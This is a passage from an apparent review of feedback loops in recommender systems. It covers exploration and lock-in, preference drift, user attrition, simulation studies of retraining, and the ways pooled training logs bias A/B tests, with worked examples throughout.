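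This locked-in recommender is performatively stable because its new log contains only showings of A, so the wrong estimate for B produces no error for training to correct. The example also shows that strong convexity is a restrictive assumption. When the log contains no showings of B, every estimate for B fits it equally well, so the loss is not strongly convex unless engineers add a penalty.

Exploration can end this lock-in. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) defines a common version, the ε-greedy rule, which picks items at random in a fixed share of cases and otherwise picks those with the best average response. (Here ε is the share of showings chosen at random, not a measure of sensitivity.) Suppose the platform splits 5 percent of the next 10,000 showings at random between A and B. B gets about 250 of these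 showings and 30 clicks. It now has 38 clicks in 350 showings, so its estimated click rate is about 10.9 percent, higher than A's.

The switch would usually come sooner. B's estimate passes 10 percent after about 100 random showings, or about 4,000 showings in all, and the rule favours B from then on. Continuing to explore loses only about 5 clicks in every 10,000 showings, because A is nearly as good. Exploration looks less practical for a catalogue of a million items, where 250 random showings of each would add up to 250 million, and new items keep arriving.

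Only the model changes here, so there is no preference shift. The change counts as learning under the test from the first section, because later users would have seen B if its first viewers had clicked 12 times instead of 8.

### When interests grow with exposure

Other models let the user change as well. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses θ for the recommender's model, as before, and μ for the user's interest in an item. The sigmoid function converts μ into a probability of clicking. In the case the paper simulates, μ rises by a small amount when the user clicks the item and falls by the same amount when she sees it and doesn't click.

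Suppose a user's interest rises by 0.01 when she clicks on an item and falls by 0.01 when she is shown it but doesn't click. If her interest is 1, she clicks 73 percent of the time, so her interest rises by about 0.0046 per showing on average. If her interest is −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Interest therefore tends to move further from zero.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest strongly degenerate if its distance from its starting value grows to infinity, so the user ends up almost certain to click or almost certain not to. A weaker form requires only that the distance exceed any given limit at some point, even if it later shrinks. They prove that interest is strongly degenerate if the size of each step is limited and the average step makes high interest higher and low interest lower by at least some fixed amount.

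Jiang and colleagues prove these theorems for a single item shown to the user repeatedly, so the results describe preference shift alone, with no choice by the recommender. The recommender's model affects only how fast preferences degenerate, because it determines how often the user sees each item. Even random recommendations lead to degeneration, though slowly. A perfectly accurate model can speed it up by concentrating on the items whose appeal grows fastest, and some exploration can also speed it up by uncovering those items. Jiang and colleagues suggest combining continuous exploration with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that the system can limit how often a user sees any one item.

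How interest changes over time depends on whether exposure increases it. Jiang and colleagues also study a simpler rule in which the next interest equals b + (1 + k) × the last interest, the same form as the watch-time equation. If k is positive, interest normally keeps changing without limit. If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k, as it might for someone who gets tired of cooking videos. The theory doesn't show which kind of person is more common, and the answer probably differs between music and news.

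Khritankov and Pilkevich ask whether users who behave less predictably would escape the feedback loop. Random fluctuations that average out to zero don't prevent interest from growing without limit. But if a user has some chance at each step of dropping an interest and starting afresh, her expected interest has an upper bound. If interest changes by an average of 0.005 per step, a 1 in 100 chance of a full restart gives a bound of about 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 percent chance of clicking. A 1 in 1,000 chance gives a bound of about 5, or a 99 percent chance of clicking, so a user can become almost certain to click even when her expected interest is bounded.

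The paper describes a hidden feedback loop as one that narrows recommendations to a few items, but its formal definition measures growth in the user's interest, which is again a preference shift. The proofs address model change only by assuming that the recommended set has already stopped changing, a condition called "constant best levers", so they can't explain how a model locks in, as it did with A and B. In the paper's simulations, interest also grew under rules that broke this assumption.

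*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models how a user's preferences and the recommendations change together. The recommender scores items by matrix factorisation, the embedding method described in the first section, and chooses items at random, favouring those with higher scores. A company summary, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), states the main assumption that users drift slightly towards recommendations that suit them and away from others. Without outside intervention, even mild drift leaves the feedback loop between user and recommender with no fixed point, and recommendations concentrate on one category. This drift is the preference shift, and the model changes as the recommender picks up the user's signals and its scores rise. The result depends on the drift, so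 a narrowing feed on a platform whose users don't drift would need a different explanation.

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested a remedy on a large video recommender. They moved videos with borderline nudity down the rankings for users who consistently saw a lot of them. These users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 percent. The result supports the remedy more than the theory, because the reported outcomes, exposure and engagement, don't measure drift. If people had come to want these videos, one might have expected engagement to fall. The recommender may instead have overestimated their interest.

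Users can also change while their recommendations stay the same. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) analyses a recommender that always shows each user the creator whose opinions are closest to hers. If creators never change their views, her opinion moves in a straight line towards that creator's. The recommender never shows her a different creator, so an auditor who compared her recommendations over time would find no change.

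### When users leave

The mix of people in a recommender's log can change even if nobody's tastes do. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a mainstream group and a niche group with fixed preferences. The recommender guesses which group each visitor belongs to. Members of a group visit more often after correct guesses and less often after wrong ones. The recommender's parameters adapt much faster than people's visiting habits.

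If the mainstream group's share of users exceeds a threshold, visits from niche users decline. The log then contains fewer niche choices, so the model serves niche users worse and more of them stay away. Under a further condition, niche users eventually disappear. Both the model and its audience change, but no user's preferences shift. If the groups' features differ enough, the recommender can serve both groups and both stay.

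The threshold moves as the audience changes. In one example, the mainstream share is 50 percent and the threshold starts at 53.2 percent, so both groups begin to visit more often. Then the threshold drops to 49 percent and the niche group leaves. A company that stopped measuring early would have reported that both groups were visiting more often. The groups in this example are equal in size, so a niche group can lose out because its features overlap with the mainstream group's, even when it isn't outnumbered.

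Shashidhar and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon Music, fitted the model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. They counted users as having left after 30 days without an interaction. Nearly half of the users who mostly played niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. The fitted model met the conditions for niche users to leave, and in a simulation they did. These results make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show that retraining drove anyone away. Niche listeners might have left because the catalogue lacked their music.

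### Estimating the feedback in a real system

In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that most formal models of content recommendation aim to anticipate or control effects on society, while monitoring has received less attention. Monitoring would require estimates of quantities that theorists are free to choose, such as the sensitivity ε, the rate of drift or the chance of a restart. Khritankov and Pilkevich, for instance, leave estimating the quantities in their model from actual users to future research.

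Hardt shows how to calculate the feedback strength from only three successive versions of the model. In the watch-time example with ε = 0.5, the predictions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 rise by 0.1 and then by 0.05. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the feedback strength, 0.5. Subtracting half of the first prediction from the second then gives the stable signal, 0.2. An operator that saved these versions could do this calculation without waiting for the loop to settle.

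The method fails if anything else changes between the versions. A school holiday that raised watch time would alter the ratio, and so would a gradual change in how strongly people respond to promotion. Perdomo and colleagues rule out such changes by assuming that the same model produces the same distribution of data whenever the operator deploys it. A company could test this assumption by giving last year's saved model, with the same catalogue, to a random sample of today's users. If their choices differed from last year's, the users or their circumstances had changed.

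## What simulations of repeated retraining find

Simulations let researchers follow a recommender through many rounds of retraining without a company's help. In most simulations, they train a recommender on initial data, often real ratings or purchases, and use it to produce a list for each simulated user. A choice model, which is a rule for how users respond to a list, determines what each user picks. The researchers add these picks to the training data, retrain the recommender and repeat.

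Someone who runs a simulation has the data that outsiders lack on a real platform, including the full log, every version of the model and sometimes the users' true preferences. The weak point is the choice model, because it replaces real people and researchers seldom check it against their behavior.

### Training once or many times

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained repeatedly. The simulation had 100 users whose preferences never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user picked one item they had not picked before. Their choice depended on how much they expected to like an item and how high it ranked in their list. They chose the second-ranked item over the first only if they expected to like it about 1.7 times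 as much.

In one condition, users picked from new items for 50 steps, the recommender trained once on those picks, and the simulation ran for another 50 steps. In the other, the recommender trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. The researchers tested four common types of recommender, one that ranked items at random, and an ideal one that had access to users' true preferences.

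Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users had become with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users picked divided by the number that either picked. If two users pick ten items each and five are the same, their index is 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they subtracted the overlap that the ideal recommender produced.

When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference later disappeared. With repeated training, the difference kept growing under all four common recommenders, and users didn't like their choices any better. Users who benefited less from their choices had generally become more like their nearest neighbours. As in the lock-in between items A and B, this happened without any change in users' preferences, which were fixed.

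Of the simulations described here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of retraining, but it doesn't isolate it fully. The recommender that trained once could suggest only items that existed when it was trained, and users never picked an item twice. Its influence may have faded partly because users had already picked its best suggestions.

### How popular items pull ahead

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, starting from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users of the research website MovieLens. The first recommended the most popular films that a user had not yet rated, the second relied on the ratings of similar users, and the third, BPR, used embeddings. Under all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose and the share of the catalogue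 that appeared in anyone's list shrank. Both effects were strongest under BPR.

A short calculation in the paper explains the mechanism. If recommended films are more popular than the average entry in the log by a gap θ, then adding K picks to a log D raises the log's average popularity:

rise in average popularity = K × θ / (|D| + K)

If the log holds 1,000,000 ratings, users add 6,000 picks, and the gap is 500 ratings per film, the average rises by about 3 ratings. If the log held only the latest 24,000 ratings, the same picks would raise the average by 100. By this formula, a recommender that trains only on recent data, as YouTube Music's does, could drift towards popular items much faster than one that keeps its whole history. The calculation assumes that the gap stays positive in every round, which may not be true for every recommender.

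Mansoury and colleagues also compared men and women. Women made up 28 percent of users and supplied a quarter of the ratings. Over the rounds, the mix of genres in women's profiles moved towards that of the whole population, which was mostly men. Women's profiles also moved further from their starting point than men's did.

This convergence results largely from the choice model. Simulated users picked films by rank alone, and the probability of picking a film fell exponentially with each place down the list. A simulated woman was therefore as likely as a simulated man to accept the top film, even if it didn't suit her. A real woman could have ignored it, and the recommender could have learned from that. Mansoury and colleagues point out that the users' profiles changed, not their underlying tastes.

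### The diversity paradox

Recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied while making overall consumption less varied. Suppose 100 people each buy a different book, and then all of them also buy the same bestseller because a recommender suggested it. Each person now has two books instead of one, but the bestseller accounts for half of all sales. Researchers call this pattern the diversity paradox.

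In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated the feedback loop between user choices and recommendations, using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. They retrained seven recommenders every simulated month for two years. The main parameter was the adoption rate, the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all purchases.

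Raising the adoption rate from 0 to 1 spread each person's purchases more evenly on average, lowering the average individual Gini coefficient by 11 to 35 percent, depending on the recommender. Diversity across all customers' purchases combined usually fell, by up to 28 percent. The effect on how alike customers became varied most between recommenders. The average overlap between two customers rose by 110 percent under LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, and fell by 33 percent under NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven.

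*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, adds a second data set. It simulates 1,021 Amazon customers choosing among 1,448 items, and 366 users of the music service Last.fm choosing among 9,254 artists. The researchers tested eight recommenders, again retraining them monthly for two years. In the first year, each retraining used all the data so far, and in the second it used the latest twelve months plus the initial data. Lists had 20 items, and each configuration was run five times.

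At the end of the two years, the Amazon results largely matched the earlier ones. The Gini coefficient for all customers together rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 with full adoption under SpectralCF, the recommender with the strongest effect. In an example with the same recommender, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36 percent and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86 percent. Overlap between customers more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. On Last.fm, overlap rose by at most 15 percent, and overall concentration changed little.

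At higher levels of adoption, each person's consumption was again more even, slightly on Amazon and sharply on Last.fm. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held adoption fixed and followed users from month to month, each person's consumption became steadily less even, in both data sets and under every recommender. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory" and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

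Their results don't support the second half of that conclusion very well. They report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where users never pick from a recommended list and so the recommender can't narrow their choices. Barlacchi and colleagues also find that adoption mainly changes where the curve starts and has little effect on its trend. If so, throughout the two years, people who follow recommendations have more even consumption than people who don't, and evenness declines in both groups for some other reason.

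The choice model may be the reason. When users choose independently, 40 percent of the items they consider are ones they have often picked before, and another 40 percent are generally popular, so habits can reinforce themselves without a recommender.

The measure may also contribute to the decline. It covers only items that a person has already picked, so someone who buys nothing but coffee has a Gini coefficient of 0, which counts as perfectly even. Suppose that, on every purchase, a customer has a 10 in 12 chance of buying coffee, a 1 in 12 chance of buying batteries and a 1 in 12 chance of buying socks. After three purchases she has most likely bought only coffee and scores 0. After twelve purchases, typical counts of 10, 1 and 1 give a score of 0.5. Her score rises even though her habits haven't changed, because a longer record reflects them more accurately. The paper's definition refers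 to a person's consumption history, so growing histories could explain part of the decline, although the six months of initial data would reduce this effect.

Trying something new can also count as a loss of diversity. A person who has bought coffee and batteries ten times each scores 0, and buying her first pair of socks raises her score to 0.29. A fall in the score doesn't necessarily mean that users are exploring, either. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that under SpectralCF, the Last.fm users mostly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already played.

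### Concentration in a model's item codes

These studies mostly measure what users consume. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the recommender. Their simulator, RecLoop, covers generative recommenders, which represent each item as a short sequence of codes and recommend an item by generating its codes one at a time. The codes work somewhat like a library shelf mark, in that the first picks out a broad region of the catalogue and the later ones narrow it down.

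RecLoop is also unusual in using a language model, Qwen3-8B, to play each user. The model uses a profile that it wrote from a real Amazon customer's history. In every round it must pick one of five recommended products. Every five rounds it revises the profile based on its picks, so simulated tastes can change as well. Yang and colleagues ran 15 rounds with about 4,900 users on office products and 19,400 on toys and games, and retrained the recommender after each round. They compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and an open version of Kuaishou's OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec.

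For office products, different users' lists grew more alike under the conventional recommenders. By the last round, the average Jaccard index between two users' lists was 0.223 for SASRec, a conventional recommender, and 0.064 for OneRec, a generative one. For comparison, two five-product lists that share two products score 0.25, and two that share one product score 0.11. The generative recommenders also generally kept a wider range of product categories in each user's list.

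In the toys data, appearances became concentrated on fewer products under both SASRec and TIGER. The Gini coefficient of how often each product appeared rose from 0.598 to 0.907 under SASRec and from 0.933 to 0.970 under TIGER. TIGER's increase was smaller, but its coefficient started near the maximum of 1 and ended higher than SASRec's.

The codes changed more. For office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27 percent of TIGER's recommendations in the first round and 87 percent in the last. The variety of codes within each user's list, measured by entropy, fell by 54 percent for the first code but only 13 percent for the last. TIGER was therefore recommending from fewer broad groups of products, while still offering different products within each group. For OneRec, this variety fell by between 13 and 19 percent at each code level.

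Yang and colleagues compute this measure by looking up the codes of the products in the recommended lists. It therefore records behaviour, sorted by the model's own categories, although they describe it as a model-level measure and call the narrowing structural. A change in the parameters that left every list unchanged would not affect it. The measure also doesn't isolate learning, because each user's history grows from round to round, and a frozen model might have narrowed its lists in response to those histories.

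However, the codes can also be built from users' choices. Yang and colleagues compared codes built from product descriptions with codes built from past purchases, which tend to place popular products near one another. The purchase-based codes lost more variety at the finest level with TIGER on office products, but the description-based codes lost more with OneRec on toys, so neither kind reliably preserves more variety.

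Yang and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences between models could be due to chance, though a drop as large as TIGER's is unlikely to be. They also did not calibrate the simulated users against real ones, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how severe the effect is on a real platform.

### How model collapse differs

The narrowing resembles model collapse, the deterioration of generative models that train on earlier versions' output. Rare material tends to disappear first. If one in every 100 documents that a model generates concerns a rare disease, and its successor trains on a random sample of 100 documents from that output, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor would then rarely if ever write about it, leaving few or no examples for the next version.

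A recommender can lose an item in a similar way, as happened to item B in the lock-in example. But it trains on people's choices among its outputs, which add information from outside the model. Someone who skips ten popular songs and searches for an obscure one gives the recommender evidence against its ranking. The obscure song also stays in the catalogue, so exploration can bring it back into recommendations, whereas a collapsed model has lost the material unless its developers return to older data.

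The comparison with model collapse is closer when users' choices reflect less of what they want. In the simulation by Mansoury and colleagues, users' choices depended only on an item's rank, so the new training data mostly repeated the recommender's own ranking. That is close to model collapse, and probably further from a real platform. RecLoop replaces the human chooser with a second model. Kuaishou's live version of OneRec lies in between, because it learns from both what people actually watch and another model's scores.

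### How much depends on the simulated user

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested whether one choice model can represent all users. They took 2,461 MovieLens users who had rated films throughout 2008, 2009 and 2010, trained five recommenders on the first year and simulated the next two in 24 rounds of 30 days. They ran the simulation with 14 choice models, including random picks, picks of the most popular films and several versions of the rank-based rule that Mansoury and colleagues used. They compared each simulated user's choices with the films the real person went on to rate.

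A steep version of the rank-based rule gave the best match on genres for more users than any other model, but for at most 25.8 percent of users under any recommender. The best model varied slightly less between users than this figure suggests, because five of the 14 models were the same rule with different slopes. Under the recommender that produced the 25.8 percent figure, those five together gave the best match for 54 percent of users.

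A more serious problem is that none of the models predicted people's choices well. With the same recommender, a simulated user's picks for a period included at least one film that the real person rated in that period only 1.6 to 3.4 percent of the time. Ungruh and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of picks from a catalogue of almost 14,000 films. The genre scores were much higher, up to 0.873 out of 1 for a single choice model, but random picks from random recommendations scored 0.840. The profiles included each person's real ratings from before the simulation, which probably accounts for much of the match.

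Assigning each user the choice model that fit them best raised the top score only to 0.878. The choice model that best matched individual films often matched genres worst, so researchers have to decide which aspect of behaviour a simulation should reproduce.

*Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender. It proposes simulating deliberately extreme users instead, to find out what range of behaviour a system is capable of. If a recommender severely narrows what it recommends to a simulated user who always clicks the first item, its operator learns of a possible failure, but not how many real people would experience it.

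The other response is to look for results that recur under different assumptions. Ungruh and colleagues did not test which findings about feedback loops hold when the choice model changes, but other studies allow a rough comparison. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026), simulated users picked at random from lists of 30, with no preference for popular items or high positions. Some recommenders still became more biased towards popular items and less diverse over time. Similar concentration appears when users pick by rank and when a language model picks for them, so it doesn't require one particular kind of user.

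The effect depends on the recommender. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), another edition of the survey by Pappalardo and colleagues, describes a simulation on MovieLens in which a recommender based on similar users increased the concentration of sales, while one based on items' content reduced it. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, overall diversity was about the same with NeuMF as without recommendations. The effect on how alike users become varies even more, since among recommenders trained on the same purchases, some made users more alike and others made them less alike.

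How researchers simulate users may matter most when they test a remedy. Holzleitner and colleagues tested two methods that re-rank a finished list to correct its bias towards popular items, and found that the benefits can last through repeated retraining if the method is well configured. In the live experiment on YouTube Music, however, the learning loop neutralised a boost that engineers applied at the last step. One possible explanation is that simulated users who pick at random will choose any item that re-ranking puts on their list, so the recommender learns that people like it, whereas real listeners can skip it.

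Researchers could also run the first section's test for learning almost exactly in a simulation, by copying the simulation at round ten and changing only other users' choices in one copy. Chaney and colleagues, Mansoury and colleagues, Barlacchi and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all had the data and models to do this, but none reports such a comparison.

The effect of the retraining interval is also unclear. In 2025 Barlacchi and colleagues said that retraining frequency probably influences the results but left the question for later, and their 2026 study again used monthly retraining. Several large platforms retrain daily or within minutes, so even a simulation with realistic users would need to retrain much more often to represent those platforms.

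## What experiments inside platforms reveal and miss

A company with a live recommender can experiment on real users instead of simulating them. In the usual A/B test, a random group of users gets a new version of the recommender (the treatment) and the others keep the existing one (the control). If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the company normally attributes the difference to the new version.

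This reasoning relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which has two parts. "No interference" means that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users get. "No hidden treatments" means that each version is the same for everyone who gets it, whatever happens elsewhere in the test.

A recommender that learns during the test can break both parts. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) describes training both versions on one pooled log as standard practice. A treated user's click can then change what control users see, as one person's click changed another's top item in the worked example. The treatment also becomes a version nobody plans to launch, because it has learned partly from the old version's users.

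The company wants to compare a world where everybody gets the new version with one where everybody gets the old version, with each version learning only from the choices of its own users. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), from Google and Berkeley, call the difference between these worlds the total treatment effect. An A/B test in which both versions learn from a pooled log reproduces neither world, and the researchers call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

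Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: how likely a user is to finish the video and how long she will watch. People finish short videos more often but spend more time on long ones. If the treatment puts more weight on watching time, treated users see more long videos, and the pooled log then contains more reactions to long videos. This changes both versions' predictions, so control users may get different recommendations even though the control's formula stayed the same.

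Control users' lists can change because treated users chose differently. This is a nuisance for engineers, but it is also evidence of learning, because it is the kind of change the earlier test for learning is meant to detect.

### How a pooled log can reverse a result

Brennan and colleagues model the outcome for a user i, such as how much she watches, as a sum of three parts:

outcome = β + δ × M + Σ w_ij × γ

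Here β is the basic effect of the version she has, M is the number of items in the catalogue and δ is what her version gains from each item. The last term sums what her version gains from the choices of every other user j. The weight w_ij is larger when j's choices are more informative about i's tastes, and γ is the value of that information, which can depend on both users' versions.

Suppose two versions of a recommender use the same catalogue. Before any learning from other users, the control gives an outcome of 10, and the treatment gives only 9 because it recommends some unfamiliar items. Those recommendations produce useful data, so learning from treated users adds 3 points to either version, while learning from control users adds 1. The outcome would be 11 if every user got the control and 12 if every user got the treatment, so the company should launch the treatment.

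Suppose a company tests a recommender that explores, meaning it sometimes shows items it is unsure about to learn how users respond. The test splits users evenly between this version and a control that doesn't explore, but both learn from the same pooled log. The exploration data raises both scores by 2 points, half of what it would add if everyone used the exploring version. Exploring also lowers that version's own score by 1 point, so it scores 11 and the control scores 12. The company keeps the control, although the control would score 10 if everyone used it and the exploring version would score 13.

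Brennan and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, adapting Chaney and colleagues' set-up. They compared four recommenders in pairs: an ideal one, a random one, one that recommends items similar to a user's past choices, and one that recommends what similar users chose. In the worst cases, pooling exaggerated the rate at which users took up a recommender's suggestions by a factor of nearly ten. The bias often shrank as the recommender's share of users grew, which suggests that the recommender had been benefiting from its competitor's data. The bias was also often lopsided, with one recommender benefiting more than the other from the shared data.

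### A boost that spread to other countries

The field evidence comes from a recommender with millions of users, which Brennan and colleagues don't name. In a 25 percent test, the company randomly assigned whole countries to treatment or control and boosted recently published content in the treated ones. If the treatment and control versions of the recommender had been independent, the boost should not have affected the control countries.

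The researchers measured each country's exposure to the treatment by how much its users had engaged, before the test, with the same content as users in treated countries. Among control countries, users in those with more exposure engaged more with recently published content during the test, relative to the period before it. According to Brennan and colleagues, the boost generated data on which new items people liked, and the shared model learned from these data to recommend the items to people with similar tastes elsewhere. In treated countries, the correlation with exposure was near zero, perhaps because users there were already getting plenty of new content.

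This is some of the most direct public evidence that one group's choices changed what a deployed recommender showed another group, but it is weaker than a randomised result. The company randomised which countries got the boost, but it could not randomise how much content countries have in common. A country that watches a lot of international content will have high exposure under almost any assignment, and these countries may have been turning to new releases anyway. The outcome is also engagement, so the test doesn't show that the recommendations themselves changed. People could instead have heard about the new videos from friends abroad, although randomising by country reduces this problem.

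Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis isn't fully rigorous. They report correlations and don't estimate how much the treated countries increased viewing in the control countries. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) cites the test as demonstrating that symbiosis bias exists, a stronger claim than these data support.

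### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own users' choices, which Brennan and colleagues call a data-diverted experiment. This stops the versions from learning from each other's users, but each now has less data than it would have after a launch. In the example above, each version learns from half as many people, so the control and treatment both score 10.5 and the test shows no difference.

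Another remedy is to randomise groups of similar users, such as countries, instead of individuals. Each version still trains on the whole log, but most of the relevant data come from users assigned the same version. If 80 percent of what a version can learn about a user comes from her group, the control scores 11.2 and the treatment 11.8. This test picks the right version but measures only 60 percent of the true effect.

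| Design | Control | Treatment | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate worlds (the true effect) | 11 | 12 | +1 |
| Pooled log | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| Separate training data | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Randomised groups | 11.2 | 11.8 | +0.6 |

Randomised groups do well here because 80 percent is a generous assumption. Randomising by group also makes the estimate less precise, since a test on 100 countries has closer to 100 independent observations than to 100 million. In the simulations, this design had wider margins of error, but it did not add a new bias in the opposite direction, which the other designs could do.

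A company can also split both the users and the items, so that treated users see only treated items. Neither version then learns about an item from the other's users, but each has only half the catalogue to recommend from, which creates another bias if one version benefits more from a large catalogue. When Brennan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes fell into fairly distinct groups, splitting users and items reduced the bias in the measured effect most, and randomising groups reduced it least. The order of the methods depended on which recommenders were compared and how distinct the groups were. For one pair of recommenders, splitting users and items gave the largest bias in one recommender's take-up rate when the groups were most distinct.

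Si's remedy keeps all the data but weights them. A separate model estimates the probability that each data point came from the treatment. Suppose half of all users are in the treatment, and a data point about a certain long video has an 80 percent chance of coming from it. That data point gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 in training the treatment version and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in training the control. Si proves that accurate weights give each version the same mix of data it would have produced by itself, and reports lower bias and variance than other methods in simulations. Brennan and colleagues object that the probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

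All of these remedies except randomised groups require the company to train two models instead of one. Li and colleagues point out that even a simple input, such as the number of likes, needs two separate counts. Companies often run many tests at once, which multiplies the extra work.

Companies can also give everyone the same version and switch between versions over time. This removes interference between groups, but people may buy in one period what they first saw in another, and sales also change for outside reasons, such as rain increasing demand for umbrellas. A model that learns would also carry what it learned under one version into the next period, unless the company reset it.

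### Changing only the data

Even without symbiosis bias, an A/B test measures only the difference between versions. If both versions narrow people's feeds by the same amount, the test shows no effect. ByteDance's live test of online training, for example, compared the accuracy of two training schedules, so it couldn't have detected a drift common to both. A better experiment for this purpose would keep the recommender's design fixed and vary only whose choices it learns from.

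Oh and colleagues at the advertising company Dable came close to this in a live test. Their recommender chooses an ad for a space on a page and bids for the space in an auction. The log contains only the auctions the recommender wins, so a competing version influences the data both by picking different ads and by bidding different amounts.

The researchers first created a reference model by giving a new model all the traffic for two days and training it only on its own data. They then froze the reference model and an older one, and split traffic between them for two days to create a mixed log. They trained further copies of the new model on different selections from that log. Finally, the reference and four copies, all frozen, each served a fifth of the traffic for three days.

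With the reference model, advertisers paid 19.58 per click in local currency. With the copy trained on the whole mixed log, they paid 9.73. With a copy of the same design trained only on the new model's share of the log, they paid 10.74, although that copy had learned nothing from the older model's choices. The gap between the reference and the first copy may therefore reflect the smaller amount of data, the different days on which the researchers collected it, or chance, rather than the older model's data. The 95 percent intervals for the reference (13.33 to 32.16) and the copy trained on the whole log (5.95 to 20.08) overlap.

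Oh and colleagues propose a compromise between pooling and splitting the data, which discards the other model's data only where the two models disagree strongly about the ad or the bid. The copy that came closest to the reference on price, at 20.02, ignored auctions in which the older model had bid more than the new one would have. A copy that filtered on both the ad and the bid came closest on the share of ads people clicked. The test covered a single advertiser on a single exchange, so it is weak evidence about content feeds. Its design is more useful than its results, since a video platform could use the same stages to compare what each copy recommends.

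### When the ordinary test still picks the better version

A company often needs to know only which version is better, and a biased estimate can still identify it. Li and colleagues studied when biased estimates are good enough for this, using bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality and learn from the results. The researchers measured performance by regret, the total reward an algorithm misses by not always choosing the best option.

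Whether the ordinary test identifies the better algorithm depends on why the other one is worse. If the worse algorithm explores too much, the test still gives the right result, because that algorithm keeps wasting choices on exploration however much data it receives. If it explores too little, the test gives the wrong result, because data from the better algorithm make up for its lack of exploration.

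The earlier example of items A and B shows how this happens. Running alone, a greedy recommender, which always shows the item with the higher estimate, would probably get stuck on A. One that also explored would find that B is better, but it would keep showing A occasionally. In an A/B test with a pooled log, the exploring recommender's random showings would soon correct the estimates that both use. The greedy one would then show B every time and perform slightly better than the other. If the company then launched the greedy recommender everywhere, the random showings would stop, and it could get stuck on the worse item in the next pair.

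Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its regret stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing. The error is therefore both severe and in the wrong direction. Their simulations with two options, 100 steps and 10,000 repetitions showed the same pattern.

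They also propose a warning sign. Companies usually start a new version on a small share of users and raise the share in steps. If the version that looks better gets more users and the average outcome across all users falls, that version may have been relying on data from the other version's exploration. Li and colleagues prove that this check detects the greedy algorithm in the cases they study and gives no false alarm when both algorithms explore. The warning could come late, however, because even a small group of users on the exploring version may supply enough data for the greedy one until the final step. The average could also fall for an unrelated reason.

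The proofs cover options whose quality is fixed and the same for every user. A personalised feed is more complicated, and the company usually doesn't know in advance whether a version explores too much or too little. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a test in which a version that favours familiar items narrowly beats one that tries new ones.

A small test can also underrate a new version for reasons mostly unrelated to exploration. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) argues that such tests tend to favour the existing version, because it produces most of the data and creators have adapted their work to it. At the gaming platform Roblox, where both researchers work, tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect, but analyses after the launch found an improvement. Changes to ranking formulas also did better after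 launch than in tests.

Zheng and Zhao give no figures for these cases, and suggest that creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format. If so, part of the improvement came from changes in the catalogue and not from the model learning. The same gap could also run the other way, and a version that looks harmless with 1 percent of users might promote harmful material once creators make more of it and the model learns from everyone's reactions.

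### Learning from random recommendations

A platform can also show some items at random and record which showings were random. The recommender's earlier estimates don't affect who sees these items, so people's reactions are a fairer guide to what they like. KuaiRand, a public data set from Kuaishou, contains reactions to videos that the platform inserted into people's feeds at random.

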